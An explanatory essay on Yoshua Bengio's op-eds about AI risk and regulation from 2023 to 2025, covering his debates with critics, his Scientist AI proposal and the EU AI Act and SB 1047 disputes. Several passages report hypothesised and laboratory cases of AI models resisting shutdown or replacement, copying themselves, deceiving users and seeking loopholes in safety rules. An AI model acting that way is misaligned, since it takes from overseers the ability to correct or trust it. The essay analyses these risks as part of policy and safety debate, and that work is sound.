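# Yoshua Bengio's newspaper op-eds on AI risk and regulation, 2023–2025

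## Who Bengio is and what he published

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Between July 2023 and December 2025 he published at least eight opinion articles on AI, five alone and three with others, in The Economist, TIME, Le Monde, Fortune and the Financial Times. Their main argument is that advanced AI could cause catastrophes and that governments should impose binding rules on the companies building it instead of trusting their promises.

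Bengio earned his degrees at McGill University in Montreal and has taught at the Université de Montréal since 1993. He founded Mila, the Quebec AI institute, and was its scientific director until 2025. In a 2023 profile, TIME traced modern language models to his 2003 work, which showed that a neural network can learn the patterns of human language by predicting the next word. In 2014 he and Ian Goodfellow found a way to train two networks against each other, one generating content and the other judging its quality. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, and he is now the most-cited living scientist in any field. He has stayed a professor and never joined a large AI company, although he co-founded Element AI, a Montreal firm that sold its operations to ServiceNow in 2020.

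The op-eds draw on Bengio's standing as a researcher. TIME's note under his byline calls him "the world's most-cited computer scientist". His citation count is good evidence that he understands how neural networks learn, but much weaker evidence that he is right about whether a bill is well drafted or how soon a disaster might come. His arguments on those questions have to be judged on their merits.

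### The change of mind in early 2023

For most of his career Bengio thought of AI as a tool for problems such as climate change and chronic disease, and expected machines as smart as humans to be decades away. Bengio (2025) wrote in *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development*, an essay for TIME, that his perspective "completely changed in January 2023", shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He was worried less by the chatbot's own abilities than by how far private laboratories had already come towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human intelligence in all areas.

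Bengio's earlier account, in an August 2023 interview with TIME, suggests a slower change of mind. He described a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT but said he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust to what it implied. He compared the experience to learning that you had been building a bomb. The two accounts are compatible if he came to the realisation in January and spent the following months absorbing it, though the later one is tidier. He and Hinton, who left Google that spring to give his own warnings, said they had reached their conclusions separately. Each estimated that AI that outperforms humans at every task was between 5 and 20 years away.

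Bengio's first public step was to sign an open letter published on 29 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and to use the pause to work on protocols that would make powerful systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy. Mila (2023) announced his support the same day and named other signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

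Bengio explained at length on his website why he signed the open letter. Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems* reproduces a passage in which he cited an "unexpected acceleration" and said he would probably not have signed such a letter a year earlier. This passage is the best contemporary support for the date he later gave, because he wrote it within weeks of the change rather than two years afterwards.

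According to LawZero's *Yoshua Bengio*, his official biography, Bengio decided in 2023 to devote the rest of his career to reducing catastrophic AI risks. That November Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, put him in charge of an international report on what scientists know about the risks of advanced AI. The full version appeared in January 2025. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build AI that is safe by design. He chaired the report for most of the period in which he wrote the op-eds. The two roles were in tension, because as chair he had to summarise evidence for governments that disagree with one another, while in the op-eds he told those governments what to do.

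### Op-eds, letters, testimony and interviews

An op-ed is a signed opinion article by an outside author, who chooses the claims and wording and is responsible for both. Much of what circulates as Bengio's opinion on AI reached the public in other forms.

People who sign an open letter usually didn't draft it, so a signature shows agreement with the letter's main demand but not necessarily with every sentence. The pause letter is one example. In August 2024 Bengio joined Hinton and others in a letter supporting SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. He also used the social network Bluesky to publicise two appeals from autumn 2025. One, with more than 200 prominent signatories, called for international "red lines" that AI must not cross. The other called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

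Bengio's op-eds of 2023 were short public versions of a case he was also making in person to legislators, at their invitation. On 26 July 2023, five days after his article in The Economist, he gave written evidence to the US Senate's judiciary committee, asking for faster regulation and much more research on safety (Bengio, 2023). He addressed a Senate forum on AI risk on 6 December, nine days after his piece in Le Monde (*Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023).

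Interviews and news reports are the most likely to be mistaken for Bengio's own op-eds, because their headlines attribute opinions to him. In November 2025 the Financial Times ran an article about his views, which he did not write, under the headline "Force AI firms to buy nuclear-style insurance, says Yoshua Bengio". His own wording was milder. When he shared the article on Bluesky, he wrote that liability insurance could be an excellent incentive for safety and was "an option worth considering". Stephen Witt wrote "The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World", a New York Times opinion essay published on 10 October 2025. Bengio praised it for capturing both the urgency of the risks and his own conviction that technical solutions are possible.

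Two other pieces by Bengio resemble the op-eds but did not appear in newspapers. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) makes a related case at essay length in the Journal of Democracy, a scholarly quarterly. The Future of Life Institute's October 2023 newsletter also mentions an article by him in the Canadian magazine Maclean's, which was about autonomous weapons and other military uses of AI rather than the regulation of companies.

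### The op-eds in order

Two of the eight op-eds addressed legislation that was still being contested. Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe wrote *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux…* (2023) with eleven other specialists while the European Union's institutions were negotiating the final text of the AI Act. France, Germany and Italy were resisting binding duties for the makers of the largest models. *Yoshua Bengio: California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024) replied in Fortune to the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had attacked the bill, SB 1047, in the same magazine. A note at the foot of the article discloses that the office of Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced the bill, facilitated the piece. It was therefore advocacy arranged with the bill's sponsor before the bill's fate was decided, though that does not make its arguments wrong.

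Bengio had a different kind of stake in his May 2025 TIME essay, which presents a research programme he was leading. Less than a month later, he launched LawZero to pursue that programme. In the essay he writes of "my team and I" without naming the organisation. In *We're Not Ready for AI's Risks*, published in TIME that December, he names LawZero and identifies himself as its founder.

TIME printed both of these essays under a second title, so the list looks longer than it is. *How to Make AI Safe* (Bengio, 2025) is on page 17 of a June 2025 issue. Its abstract covers the same material as the May essay, from AI systems' attempts at self-preservation to the proposed remedy and its three uses, so it is almost certainly that essay cut to fit one page. *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Bengio, 2025), from the 29 December issue, opens with the same sentences as the December web article,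 apart from small edits.

| Date | Outlet | Title | Co-authors | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | The Economist | *One of the "godfathers of AI" airs his concerns* | None | The week before his Senate testimony |
| Autumn 2023 (by October) | TIME | *How We Can Have AI Progress Without Sacrificing Safety or Democracy* | Daniel Privitera | The season of the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain that November |
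| 27 November 2023 | Le Monde | *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux…* ("Giving up an ambitious legal framework…") | Raja Chatila, Nicolas Miailhe and eleven others | Final negotiations on the EU's AI Act |
| 15 August 2024 | Fortune | *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* | None | Fei-Fei Li's criticism of SB 1047 |
| November 2024 | Financial Times | *AI can learn to think before it speaks* | None | The arrival of models that reason step by step before answering |
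| 9 May 2025 | TIME | *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development*; in print *How to Make AI Safe* | None | The weeks before the launch of LawZero |
| 22 October 2025 | TIME | *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* | Charlotte Stix | AI companies' growing private use of their own models |
| 11 December 2025 | TIME | *We're Not Ready for AI's Risks*; in print *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* | None | A look back at AI in 2025 |

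Bengio's 2023 op-eds discussed the danger of AI in general and the rules Europe was about to write. His 2024 pieces discussed one American bill and the new reasoning models. By 2025 he was writing about AI systems that deceive their users or resist replacement, his own alternative design, and what companies do with models the public has not seen.

Bengio may have signed other pieces in these years. His website also lists op-eds from 2026 in TIME, the Financial Times and the technology publication Transformer. The first two deal with AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers. In the third, he invites employees of the leading AI companies to ask whether their work is making the future safer.

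### The terms he uses

The European debate of 2023 centered on foundation models, large general models on which other companies build products. In Le Monde, Bengio and colleagues described their development in two phases. First, a developer trains a model on very large amounts of data with a great deal of computing power. Then that developer or another company puts the model into a system, which may be general, like ChatGPT, or adapted to an industry using the industry's own data. The legal dispute was over which of these companies should be responsible for faults introduced during training.

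"Frontier model" has largely replaced that term in Bengio's later writing, though its meaning is slightly different. It refers to one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so a model can lose that status simply because better ones appear. Legislators need a fixed test, and Bengio pointed out in Fortune that SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Regulation can also focus on computing power. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips, and compute monitoring means tracking who holds those chips and what they use them for.

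A voluntary commitment is a safety promise by a company that no law enforces. Leading developers made several to the White House and at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Much of Bengio's case for legislation starts from the difference between such promises and legal duties. Internal deployment is a company's use of its own models before, or without, releasing them to the public. Bengio and Stix, a researcher in AI governance, wrote their article about internal deployment because a law that takes effect only when a product reaches the market does not cover it.

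The remaining terms concern what AI systems might do. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction. It might search the web, write a program, run it and correct its own errors, while a plain chatbot would return one answer and wait. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. In his July 2023 testimony, Bengio told the Senate that nobody could show that any advanced AI system was safe from this. He did not claim that the systems of that year could escape control. Scientist AI, the alternative he has proposed since 2025, would explain and predict without having goals of its own. Its probabilities are supposed to be calibrated, meaning that events to which it assigns a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time.

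## The danger he describes and the safer design he proposes

In July 2023 The Economist published two guest essays that disagreed about whether AI might one day wipe out humanity. Bengio wrote one, and Blake Richards, Guillaume Lajoie, Dhanya Sridhar and Blaise Agüera y Arcas wrote the other. Agüera y Arcas was a vice president at Google, and the other three belonged to Mila, the institute Bengio had founded.

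Bengio's premise was that the risk of catastrophe already justified immediate action. A few days later he told the Senate that human-level AI might arrive within two decades and possibly within a few years, though in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* he allowed that superhuman abilities could also take decades. His opponents assumed that extinction caused by a rogue AI is very unlikely and that people would see it coming. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues in the magazine Noema, presents their case at greater length.

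### The exchange in The Economist

Richards and colleagues start from biology, where one species drives another extinct by competing for resources, hunting or changing the environment. None of these fits AI, which gets its electricity, chips and networks from people. A superintelligence would presumably understand this and keep its suppliers alive. That would change only if mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and data centres all ran without human labour, and robotics lags well behind software. People could intervene at every step towards such an economy.

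Bengio's scenario begins long before full automation. In his Journal of Democracy essay that September, he argued that an AI whose goals differed even slightly from what its makers intended could come to protect its own existence, because staying switched on helps with almost any other goal. It would then resist shutdown, copy itself to other computers and look for electricity and other resources. It might try to control people or get rid of them, especially if it could command robots.

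The argument from biology is a good answer to the fear that an AI will kill everybody next year, since the AI would soon lose its own power supply. It is weaker against an AI that controls people, which could keep the suppliers it needs. Checkpoints also work only if somebody notices them and is willing to stop. Deceptive systems would make them harder to notice, and competition would make companies less willing to stop. Richards and colleagues consider an AI that manipulates people into helping it, but they propose countering it with the kind of training and software that now protects people from phishing.

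Richards and colleagues also objected to Bengio's priorities. In May 2023 he, Hinton and the heads of several AI companies had signed a one-sentence declaration that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Richards and colleagues compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. By that reasoning, even an unlikely disaster outranks every other problem, because an infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. They pointed out that governments can pass only so many laws a year, and that society spends little on stopping asteroids because a strike is improbable and other problems are more pressing.

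Bengio had left himself open to this criticism. In the Journal of Democracy he called even the "tiniest probability" of a major catastrophe unacceptable, a rule that would forbid much ordinary science. His better argument is that nobody has shown the probability to be tiny. When experts disagree this much, a government has reason to fund research and precautions, even if it doesn't treat a catastrophe as infinitely bad. But their disagreement is not evidence that the risk is high. Richards said later that year that he would have backed a declaration calling extinction something researchers need to consider, so part of the quarrel was over how much priority it deserved.

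### The dispute with LeCun

LeCun, who worked for Meta at the time, publicly rejected the May declaration. On 22 June 2023, after The Hub had interviewed LeCun, he and Bengio took opposite sides in a public debate on whether AI research and development poses an existential risk. Bengio calls him a friend and says they have debated many times since. In July 2024 Bengio published an essay on his website, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, answering the objections he had met most often. He does not attribute them to anyone by name, but LeCun is known for several of them.

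LeCun argues that machines have no intrinsic desire for self-preservation, because evolution gave that desire to animals and nothing comparable has shaped computer programs. Bengio replies that an AI could acquire the goal in other ways. Somebody might give it that goal on purpose, or it might work out that it cannot finish its task if people switch it off. It might also seize the mechanism that delivers its rewards and then defend it. The danger could therefore remain even if LeCun is right about instinct. However, Bengio's argument requires a system that plans well ahead, which the chatbots of 2024 did not do.

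LeCun's other main point was that language models reason and plan too poorly to reach human-level intelligence, which will take new ideas. Bengio partly agreed. He thought the missing breakthrough would combine the knowledge of GPT-4 with the planning of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat human champions at Go. But nobody could be sure that breakthrough was far off, and laws, regulators and treaties take years to set up, so a government that waits until human-level AI exists will start drafting too late.

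A more practical objection is that companies will design AI that behaves well because unsafe products are bad for business. Bengio cites fossil fuels and the drug thalidomide as cases in which profit conflicted with public safety. He also replies on technical grounds that engineers decide how a model learns but have much less control over what it learns. Suppose they give it a goal G and a safety rule S, written in ordinary language. If the AI can easily reach G without breaking S on any reading, there is no problem. If G is hard to reach, the AI has to search for a reading of S that permits it, much as a company's lawyers search for a loophole. A more capable AI will be better at this search, so making the system smarter can make it less safe. Scientist AI is his attempt to design a system that becomes safer as it becomes more capable.

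### Models that think before they answer

Four months after the essay, Bengio thought the missing breakthrough might have begun. In his Financial Times op-ed *AI can learn to think before it speaks*, Bengio (2024) discussed o1, a language model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering.

He starts from psychology's distinction between "system 1" thinking, which is fast and intuitive, as when someone recognises a face, and "system 2" thinking, which is deliberate, as when someone solves a maths problem or plans a project. Researchers had long compared neural networks to system 1. AlphaGo added deliberation by searching through possible sequences of moves, guided by a network's intuitive estimates of which moves were useful, but it could only play Go. o1 brought deliberation to a model with broad knowledge by producing a very long chain of thought, a written series of intermediate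 steps. Developers could now improve a model by giving it more time to work through a problem, as well as by adding data or making it larger.

Bengio's evidence is the models' scores on the AIME, a 15-question exam that helps select students for the US mathematical olympiad. GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous model, scored about 13%, and o1 scored 83%. He wrote that o1's score placed it among the country's top 500 students. The gap is too large to dismiss, but it is stronger evidence of progress in mathematics, where answers are easy to check, than in reasoning generally.

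Bengio says better reasoning should make answers more coherent and help AI plan towards long-term goals, which autonomous agents need to do. But he notes that o1 still struggled with complex plans, and calls it "only a first step".

The evidence behind his warnings varies in quality. Testers found o1 better at deceiving people, which Bengio calls a natural consequence of getting better at reaching goals. That follows whenever deception helps reach the goal, but a model that can deceive does not necessarily tend to do so. On OpenAI's scale, o1's ability to help make biological weapons rose from low to medium, the highest level the company considered acceptable. OpenAI drew up and applied the scale itself, so a one-step rise is weak evidence of how much more dangerous o1 was, and Bengio notes that the company may have had an interest in keeping the rating down. In the December 2025 essay for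 TIME, he noted that several developers had reported crossing new biological thresholds that summer with later models.

He then argues that companies racing towards human-level AI have strong financial reasons to cut corners on safety. This is plausible, but a motive does not prove that any of them has done so, and he gives no example.

The boldest step in Bengio's argument is the forecast that models with better programming and scientific skills could speed up AI research and so bring human-level AI sooner than expected. In his 2024 essay, he had explained that once a company has trained a model that matches the best AI researchers, it can run hundreds of thousands of copies without rest, and those copies can help build a better model.

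That mechanism assumes a model as good as the best researchers, but Bengio says o1 still struggled with complex plans. The copies would also have to share chips to test their ideas, so a hundred thousand of them would get less done than a hundred thousand researchers. Weaker models could still help by writing code and analysing results. This supports his claim that research could accelerate, but does not show how much sooner human-level AI would arrive.

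Bengio concluded that regulating AI models had become more urgent, which follows if the risks are real and growing. His argument does not establish what the rules should be, and he did not propose any in this piece.

### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio proposed a technical remedy in a May 2025 essay for TIME. He cited laboratory tests in which AI models deceived, cheated or acted to avoid being replaced, but acknowledged that the settings were artificial and the consequences minor. He expected worse once AI had more autonomy, and by 2026 he was writing op-eds about AI agents that had broken into real organisations' computers.

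Bengio blames the danger on unchecked agency. Companies train models to imitate people, to please them and increasingly to act for them. His proposed Scientist AI would instead build a model of how the world works, which might include the laws of physics and knowledge of human psychology. It would use this model to generate hypotheses that could explain the observed data, and would justify its predictions with those hypotheses. Bengio thinks developers could do this by extending today's chain-of-thought methods so that the chains become structured arguments people can inspect.

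Probability matters because several hypotheses usually fit the same data. In the Journal of Democracy essay, Bengio contrasted systems that settle on one interpretation of reality with Bayesian systems, which weigh and combine every plausible interpretation. A Bayesian system estimates the chance that an action does harm by multiplying the chance of harm under each hypothesis by the probability of that hypothesis, then adding up the results.

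Suppose an AI agent that manages a company's servers proposes to delete a folder of old files. The company has set Scientist AI to block any action with more than a 1% chance of serious harm (the number is invented for this example).

| Hypothesis about the folder | Probability that it is true | Chance of harm if it is true | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the files | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
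| The payroll program reads them once a month | 8% | 50% | 4.00% |
| They are the only backup of customer records | 2% | 90% | 1.80% |
| Total | 100% | | 5.89% |

The total exceeds 1%, so Scientist AI blocks the deletion. A system that considered only the most likely hypothesis would have put the risk at 0.1% and allowed the deletion. If the agent instead proposes moving the folder to storage from which staff can restore it, and the chances of harm fall to 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%, the total is about 0.15% and Scientist AI allows the move.

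Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. If the limit were 1% and an agent took 100 independent actions, each with a 0.9% chance of harm, every action would be allowed, but the chance of at least one harmful outcome would be about 60%. Somebody also has to decide what counts as harm and where to set the limit, because prediction alone can't settle either question.

Bengio proposes three uses for Scientist AI. First, it could block dangerous actions by other AIs. Second, it could serve as a research tool, giving honest explanations to people looking for a new drug or a room-temperature superconductor. Third, it could help researchers design safe AI of human-level intelligence, and even safe superintelligence.

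### More computing power and more safety

Bengio claims that Scientist AI would become safer as it received more computing power. Training adjusts a model to minimise a score called the training objective. He says that fully minimising Scientist AI's objective would yield the only correct and consistent conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of each outcome given what the system knows. More computing power brings the system closer to those probabilities, whereas an agent bound by a safety rule would use the extra power to find better loopholes.

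The claim is persuasive for a system that has completely minimised its training objective, but less so for one that hasn't, and no real system does this completely. Extra training could improve a system's predictions on average while leaving it badly wrong about rare events, including catastrophes. Accurate answers can also be dangerous. An honest answer about how to make a pathogen more contagious would be very useful to the people Bengio worries about, so Scientist AI would still need controls on who can ask it what.

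It is also uncertain whether a predictor would stay free of goals. A research tool has to suggest which experiment to run next, and any forecast that people act on changes what happens. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Bengio said that current AIs seem to acquire unwanted goals in two ways, one of which is by imitating people, who do not want to die. Scientist AI's training would not reward imitation or flattery, which addresses two suspected sources of goals, but showing that there are no others will take experiments on a working system. Building it from existing methods also conflicts somewhat with avoiding imitation, because today's language models learned from human writing.

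Commercial pressure is another obstacle to the design. Bengio conceded in 2023 that an AI unable to act autonomously would be safer but have far fewer commercial uses, and in TIME he called the commercial drive to release agents "immense". He answers that companies could keep their agents and add Scientist AI as a check on them. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he presented non-agentic AI as a possible first step towards safe agents. LawZero plans to demonstrate the method first, then seek support from donors, governments or AI companies to scale it up. By February 2026 the Canadian government was planning a major investment in it. But checking every action takes time and money, and the checker must foresee consequences about as well as the agent does. A company in a hurry could set the limit too high or leave the check out, so the design does not remove the need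 for legal duties.

Some readers will think Bengio describes models in terms that are too human, as when he writes that they "realize" they are losing or have an "implicit self-preservation goal". In 2024 he answered a similar complaint by arguing that debates about consciousness or "true" intelligence are a distraction, because the danger depends on what a system can do and what it is trying to achieve. This is a good answer to objections about consciousness but a weaker one to objections about goals. A model might resist replacement in one test because of how the testers set it up and behave quite differently elsewhere, so a single experiment can't show whether it has a lasting goal or was reacting to a prompt.

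### What he added in December 2025

Bengio's last op-ed of 2025 gives more space to harm that people do with AI, or suffer from it, without any system escaping control. His examples include a major cyberattack that Anthropic intercepted and a University of California, Berkeley, analysis in which advanced AIs found many previously unknown software flaws. He argues that reasoning models have increased the danger from both hackers and people trying to make biological weapons.

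He also discusses emotional attachment to chatbots, which his earlier pieces on catastrophe did not cover. Chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear, and some users grow strongly attached to them. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less warm GPT-5, many people felt they had lost a friend. In extreme cases, vulnerable users have harmed themselves or others after what Bengio calls a type of "AI-induced psychosis". These harms are already happening, so concern about them does not depend on any forecast about superintelligence. By discussing them, Bengio moves closer to Richards and colleagues, who had wanted more attention paid to present dangers.

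Bengio suggested that the current approach to frontier AI might be nearing its limits in both capability and safety. This is in tension with his remark in the same essay that capabilities were growing exponentially. He was nevertheless "increasingly optimistic" that technical solutions such as LawZero's were possible, but he worried about whether anyone would develop them in time.

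## Why he wants legal duties for AI developers

A safer design helps only if companies use it, and Bengio doubts that companies racing each other will do so unless the law makes them. He argued this twice when legislators were close to a decision: in Le Monde in November 2023, with Raja Chatila, Nicolas Miailhe and eleven others, and alone in Fortune in August 2024. Both articles argue that companies should not judge their own safety, because competition tempts them to cut corners, and that governments should turn voluntary commitments into legal duties. Both add that other hazardous industries already work under safety law, and that very few developers build the largest models, so the law can exempt everyone else.

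### Promises under competition

In Fortune, Bengio wrote that corporations should not "grade their own homework" and that legal commitments would make competition fairer. Suppose two developers have each promised to test every new model for two months. If one skips the tests, it launches first and wins customers, which gives the other a reason to skip them next time. A law that punishes skipping removes that advantage. The day before the Le Monde piece appeared, Chatila had co-signed a similar argument in the AI4People Institute's *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023), an open letter to the leaders of France, Germany and Italy. The signatories warned that codes of conduct reward companies that take risks with safety at the expense of those that comply.

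Bengio himself says that the duties in SB 1047, the California bill he was defending, closely matched the leading companies' voluntary commitments. An obvious objection is that the law would add mainly paperwork if companies keep their word. Bengio can reply that the law would then burden those companies little and matter only for companies that break their commitments. But a law modelled on these commitments will also be as vague as they are.

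His homework metaphor only partly fits SB 1047. By his own description, the bill relied on developers to assess their own risks. The version that the legislature passed would also have made them hire an independent auditor to check their compliance every year from 2026, but the developers would still have made the first judgement of how dangerous a model was.

### Are AI models like cars or like programming languages?

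Bengio compares AI to medicines, aircraft, food, cars, electrical appliances and houses. These examples show that safety laws are normal, but the laws differ widely. In the United States, a drug company needs a regulator's approval before selling a new medicine, while a carmaker certifies its own cars against government standards. SB 1047 was closer to the rules for cars, except that nobody had yet agreed on what the tests should be.

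Arthur Mensch, a co-founder of the French AI company Mistral, rejected the comparison. In a statement Willison (2023) recorded on 16 November, eleven days before the Le Monde op-ed, he compared foundation models to the programming language C. People can write malicious software in C, but governments ban the software rather than regulate the language. Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) reported that Mensch had already argued in October that the people who build applications should make them safe.

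In *Protect the EU AI Act*, the Future of Life Institute answered that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models, which makes the models themselves products. A language model also differs from the programming language C because it contains knowledge and biases from its training, such as knowledge about viruses or biases about job applicants. Mensch's rule works well for harm caused by how somebody uses a model, but badly for faults that were in the model before any customer used it. The European dispute was about those faults.

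### Europe in November 2023

The European Parliament wanted the AI Act to bind the makers of foundation models directly. Its draft called for documentation for companies building on a model, and for independent experts to test the model before release and at intervals afterwards. On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing this. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. They proposed a code of conduct under which developers would publish technical sheets on their models, including the results of bias studies. Sanctions would follow only after repeated breaches.

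On the day of the Le Monde op-ed, Meyer (2023) wrote in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that, as a result, the law could cover ChatGPT, the application, but not GPT-4, the model underneath it. Meyer traced the three governments' position to national champions. Germany backed the AI company Aleph Alpha, while Cédric O, a former French digital minister close to President Macron, led Mistral's lobbying.

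Bengio and his co-signatories argued that sparing the makers of foundation models from legal duties would hurt the European economy it was meant to help, because the burden would shift to the smaller firms that build on those models. The co-signatories included Miailhe, the founder of The Future Society, which works on AI governance, and Chatila, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at the Sorbonne.

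Suppose a twelve-person firm in Lyon sells software that ranks job applications using a large company's foundation model. (The firm and all figures here are invented.) During training, the model learned to rank women lower for engineering jobs. Recruitment software counts as high-risk under the AI Act, so the firm has legal duties whether or not the model's maker has any. It tests 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the name, and the woman's version ranks lower in 600 of them. The firm can adjust the rankings afterwards, but it can't inspect the training data or retrain the model. If 200 small firms each spend €50,000 finding and patching the same fault in the model, they spend €10 million in total, while the model's maker might have fixed it once for €1 million.

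The example suits the Le Monde argument because the fault arose in training. If one of the Lyon firm's customers sets the software to prefer applicants under 35, the model's maker can do little to prevent it, and Mensch is right about who should be held responsible. But the AI Act already had rules for high-risk applications, and the dispute was over whether to add duties for model makers. The signatories therefore did not have to show that every fault begins with the model.

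### The case from French industry

O and LeCun were the best-known opponents. The Innovator's *The EU AI Act's Endgame* describes an op-ed in Les Echos, the Financial Times and other papers in which they and more than 150 other researchers, entrepreneurs and business leaders warned that over-regulating generative AI would kill innovation. O also predicted that binding rules would stop European companies from building competitive models and from getting access to the best foreign ones. Both men had something at stake, since O advised Mistral and LeCun's employer, Meta, made foundation models. Still, their worry about cost was reasonable, because a fixed compliance cost is a bigger burden for a start-up than for Google.

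Bengio's side answered by proposing to exempt small developers. In letters they signed that autumn, Bengio, Hinton and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus estimated that the rules would affect fewer than 20 companies worldwide, compared with thousands of European firms using the models. Bengio's side also argued that the cost was bearable. In December, a contributor to Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, argued that even Mistral and Aleph Alpha could afford basic safety practices.

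The Le Monde signatories went further and claimed that complying with European rules would act as a "trust label" and give European developers an advantage. The three governments, though on the other side, also expected customers to value binding rules. The Decoder reported that they worried a code binding only the large, mostly American providers would reduce trust in smaller European ones. However, OpenAI and Google can earn the same label by complying too, so it is hard to see why it would favour Mistral over them.

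### What the AI Act requires

In December 2023, negotiators agreed to keep legal duties for the makers of what the law calls "general-purpose AI models". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider must document its model for the authorities and for companies building on it, follow a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly those as capable as the most advanced, must also evaluate them, try to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The law presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

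The Lyon firm gets part of what the Le Monde signatories wanted for it. The model's maker must tell the firm what the model can and can't do and how the training data was collected and curated. But if the model falls below the systemic-risk threshold, the Act's general duties don't oblige the maker to fix the bias. If the model is also free and open-source, the maker may not owe the firm the documentation either. The Act regulates the model itself, as the signatories wanted, but small firms using small models still carry much of the burden.

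Bengio then helped work out the details as one of the independent experts who drafted a code of practice for the Commission. He chaired the working group on technical ways to reduce systemic risk, and the Commission published the code in July 2025. Companies may choose whether to sign, which makes the code resemble the code of conduct that France, Germany and Italy had wanted, but a company that refuses is still bound by the Act and must show some other way that it complies. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral among the signatories. Meta did not sign.

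Mistral's signature is evidence against O's forecast of ruin. So is Mensch's remark, which Bertuzzi (2025) reported in March, that the AI Act was premature and too focused on technology but "in a workable state" and not Europe's biggest problem. This evidence is only moderate, because the final duties were lighter than those in Parliament's draft and the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking them.

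Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to models for evaluation, order corrections, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Companies that build on others' models also have their own channel for reporting a provider, for example if its documentation never arrives, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

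According to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, Bengio signed an open letter asking the Commission to use these powers to fully enforce the duties on systemic-risk models. This is probably the appeal Soares describes, which the nonprofit SaferAI helped organise. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI said that only about 35 people at the Commission's AI Office worked on enforcement, and wanted them to focus on the few companies with the most capable models. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts. Legal duties have little effect if nobody has time to check compliance, and the Le Monde signatories did not solve that problem in their argument.

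### California's SB 1047

Bengio made the same argument for SB 1047, a bill in California, where many of the leading developers are based. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to assess the risk of severe harm, run basic safety tests and keep the ability to shut down models under their control. Bengio called this a "bare minimum" and expected it not to burden start-ups. Fortune disclosed that the office of the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had facilitated his article.

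He was replying to *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm…* (Li, 2024), published nine days earlier. Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that the bill would punish developers, stifle open-source work and cripple academic research without addressing harms such as bias and deepfakes. She too had an interest in the outcome, as she was reportedly developing an AI start-up (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

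On innovation, she objected that if somebody misused a model, the bill would hold the original developer liable as well, and that no developer can foresee every use. *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California's Proposed AI Law is Bad for Everyone*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, made the same objection. Bengio replied that regulating dangerous products is common sense. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because a carmaker is liable for faulty brakes but not usually for a driver who uses the car as a weapon.

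Marcus gave the better answer in *Dear Fei-Fei*. The bill required developers to take reasonable safeguards against a short list of critical harms, such as mass casualties and large cyberattacks. It did not require them to predict every use or guarantee that these harms would never happen. A developer could still have argued for years about what counts as reasonable, so the uncertainty Li feared was real, though much smaller than she suggested.

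### The open-source objection

Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Li wrote that SB 1047 would force every model above the threshold to include a "kill switch", and that programmers would hesitate to build on software that somebody might delete. Bengio answered that the duty covered only models under the developer's control. Once someone else has downloaded the weights, the original developer doesn't control that copy and has no duty to be able to switch it off. Bengio's argument about the kill switch was stronger because Li's article does not mention this limit.

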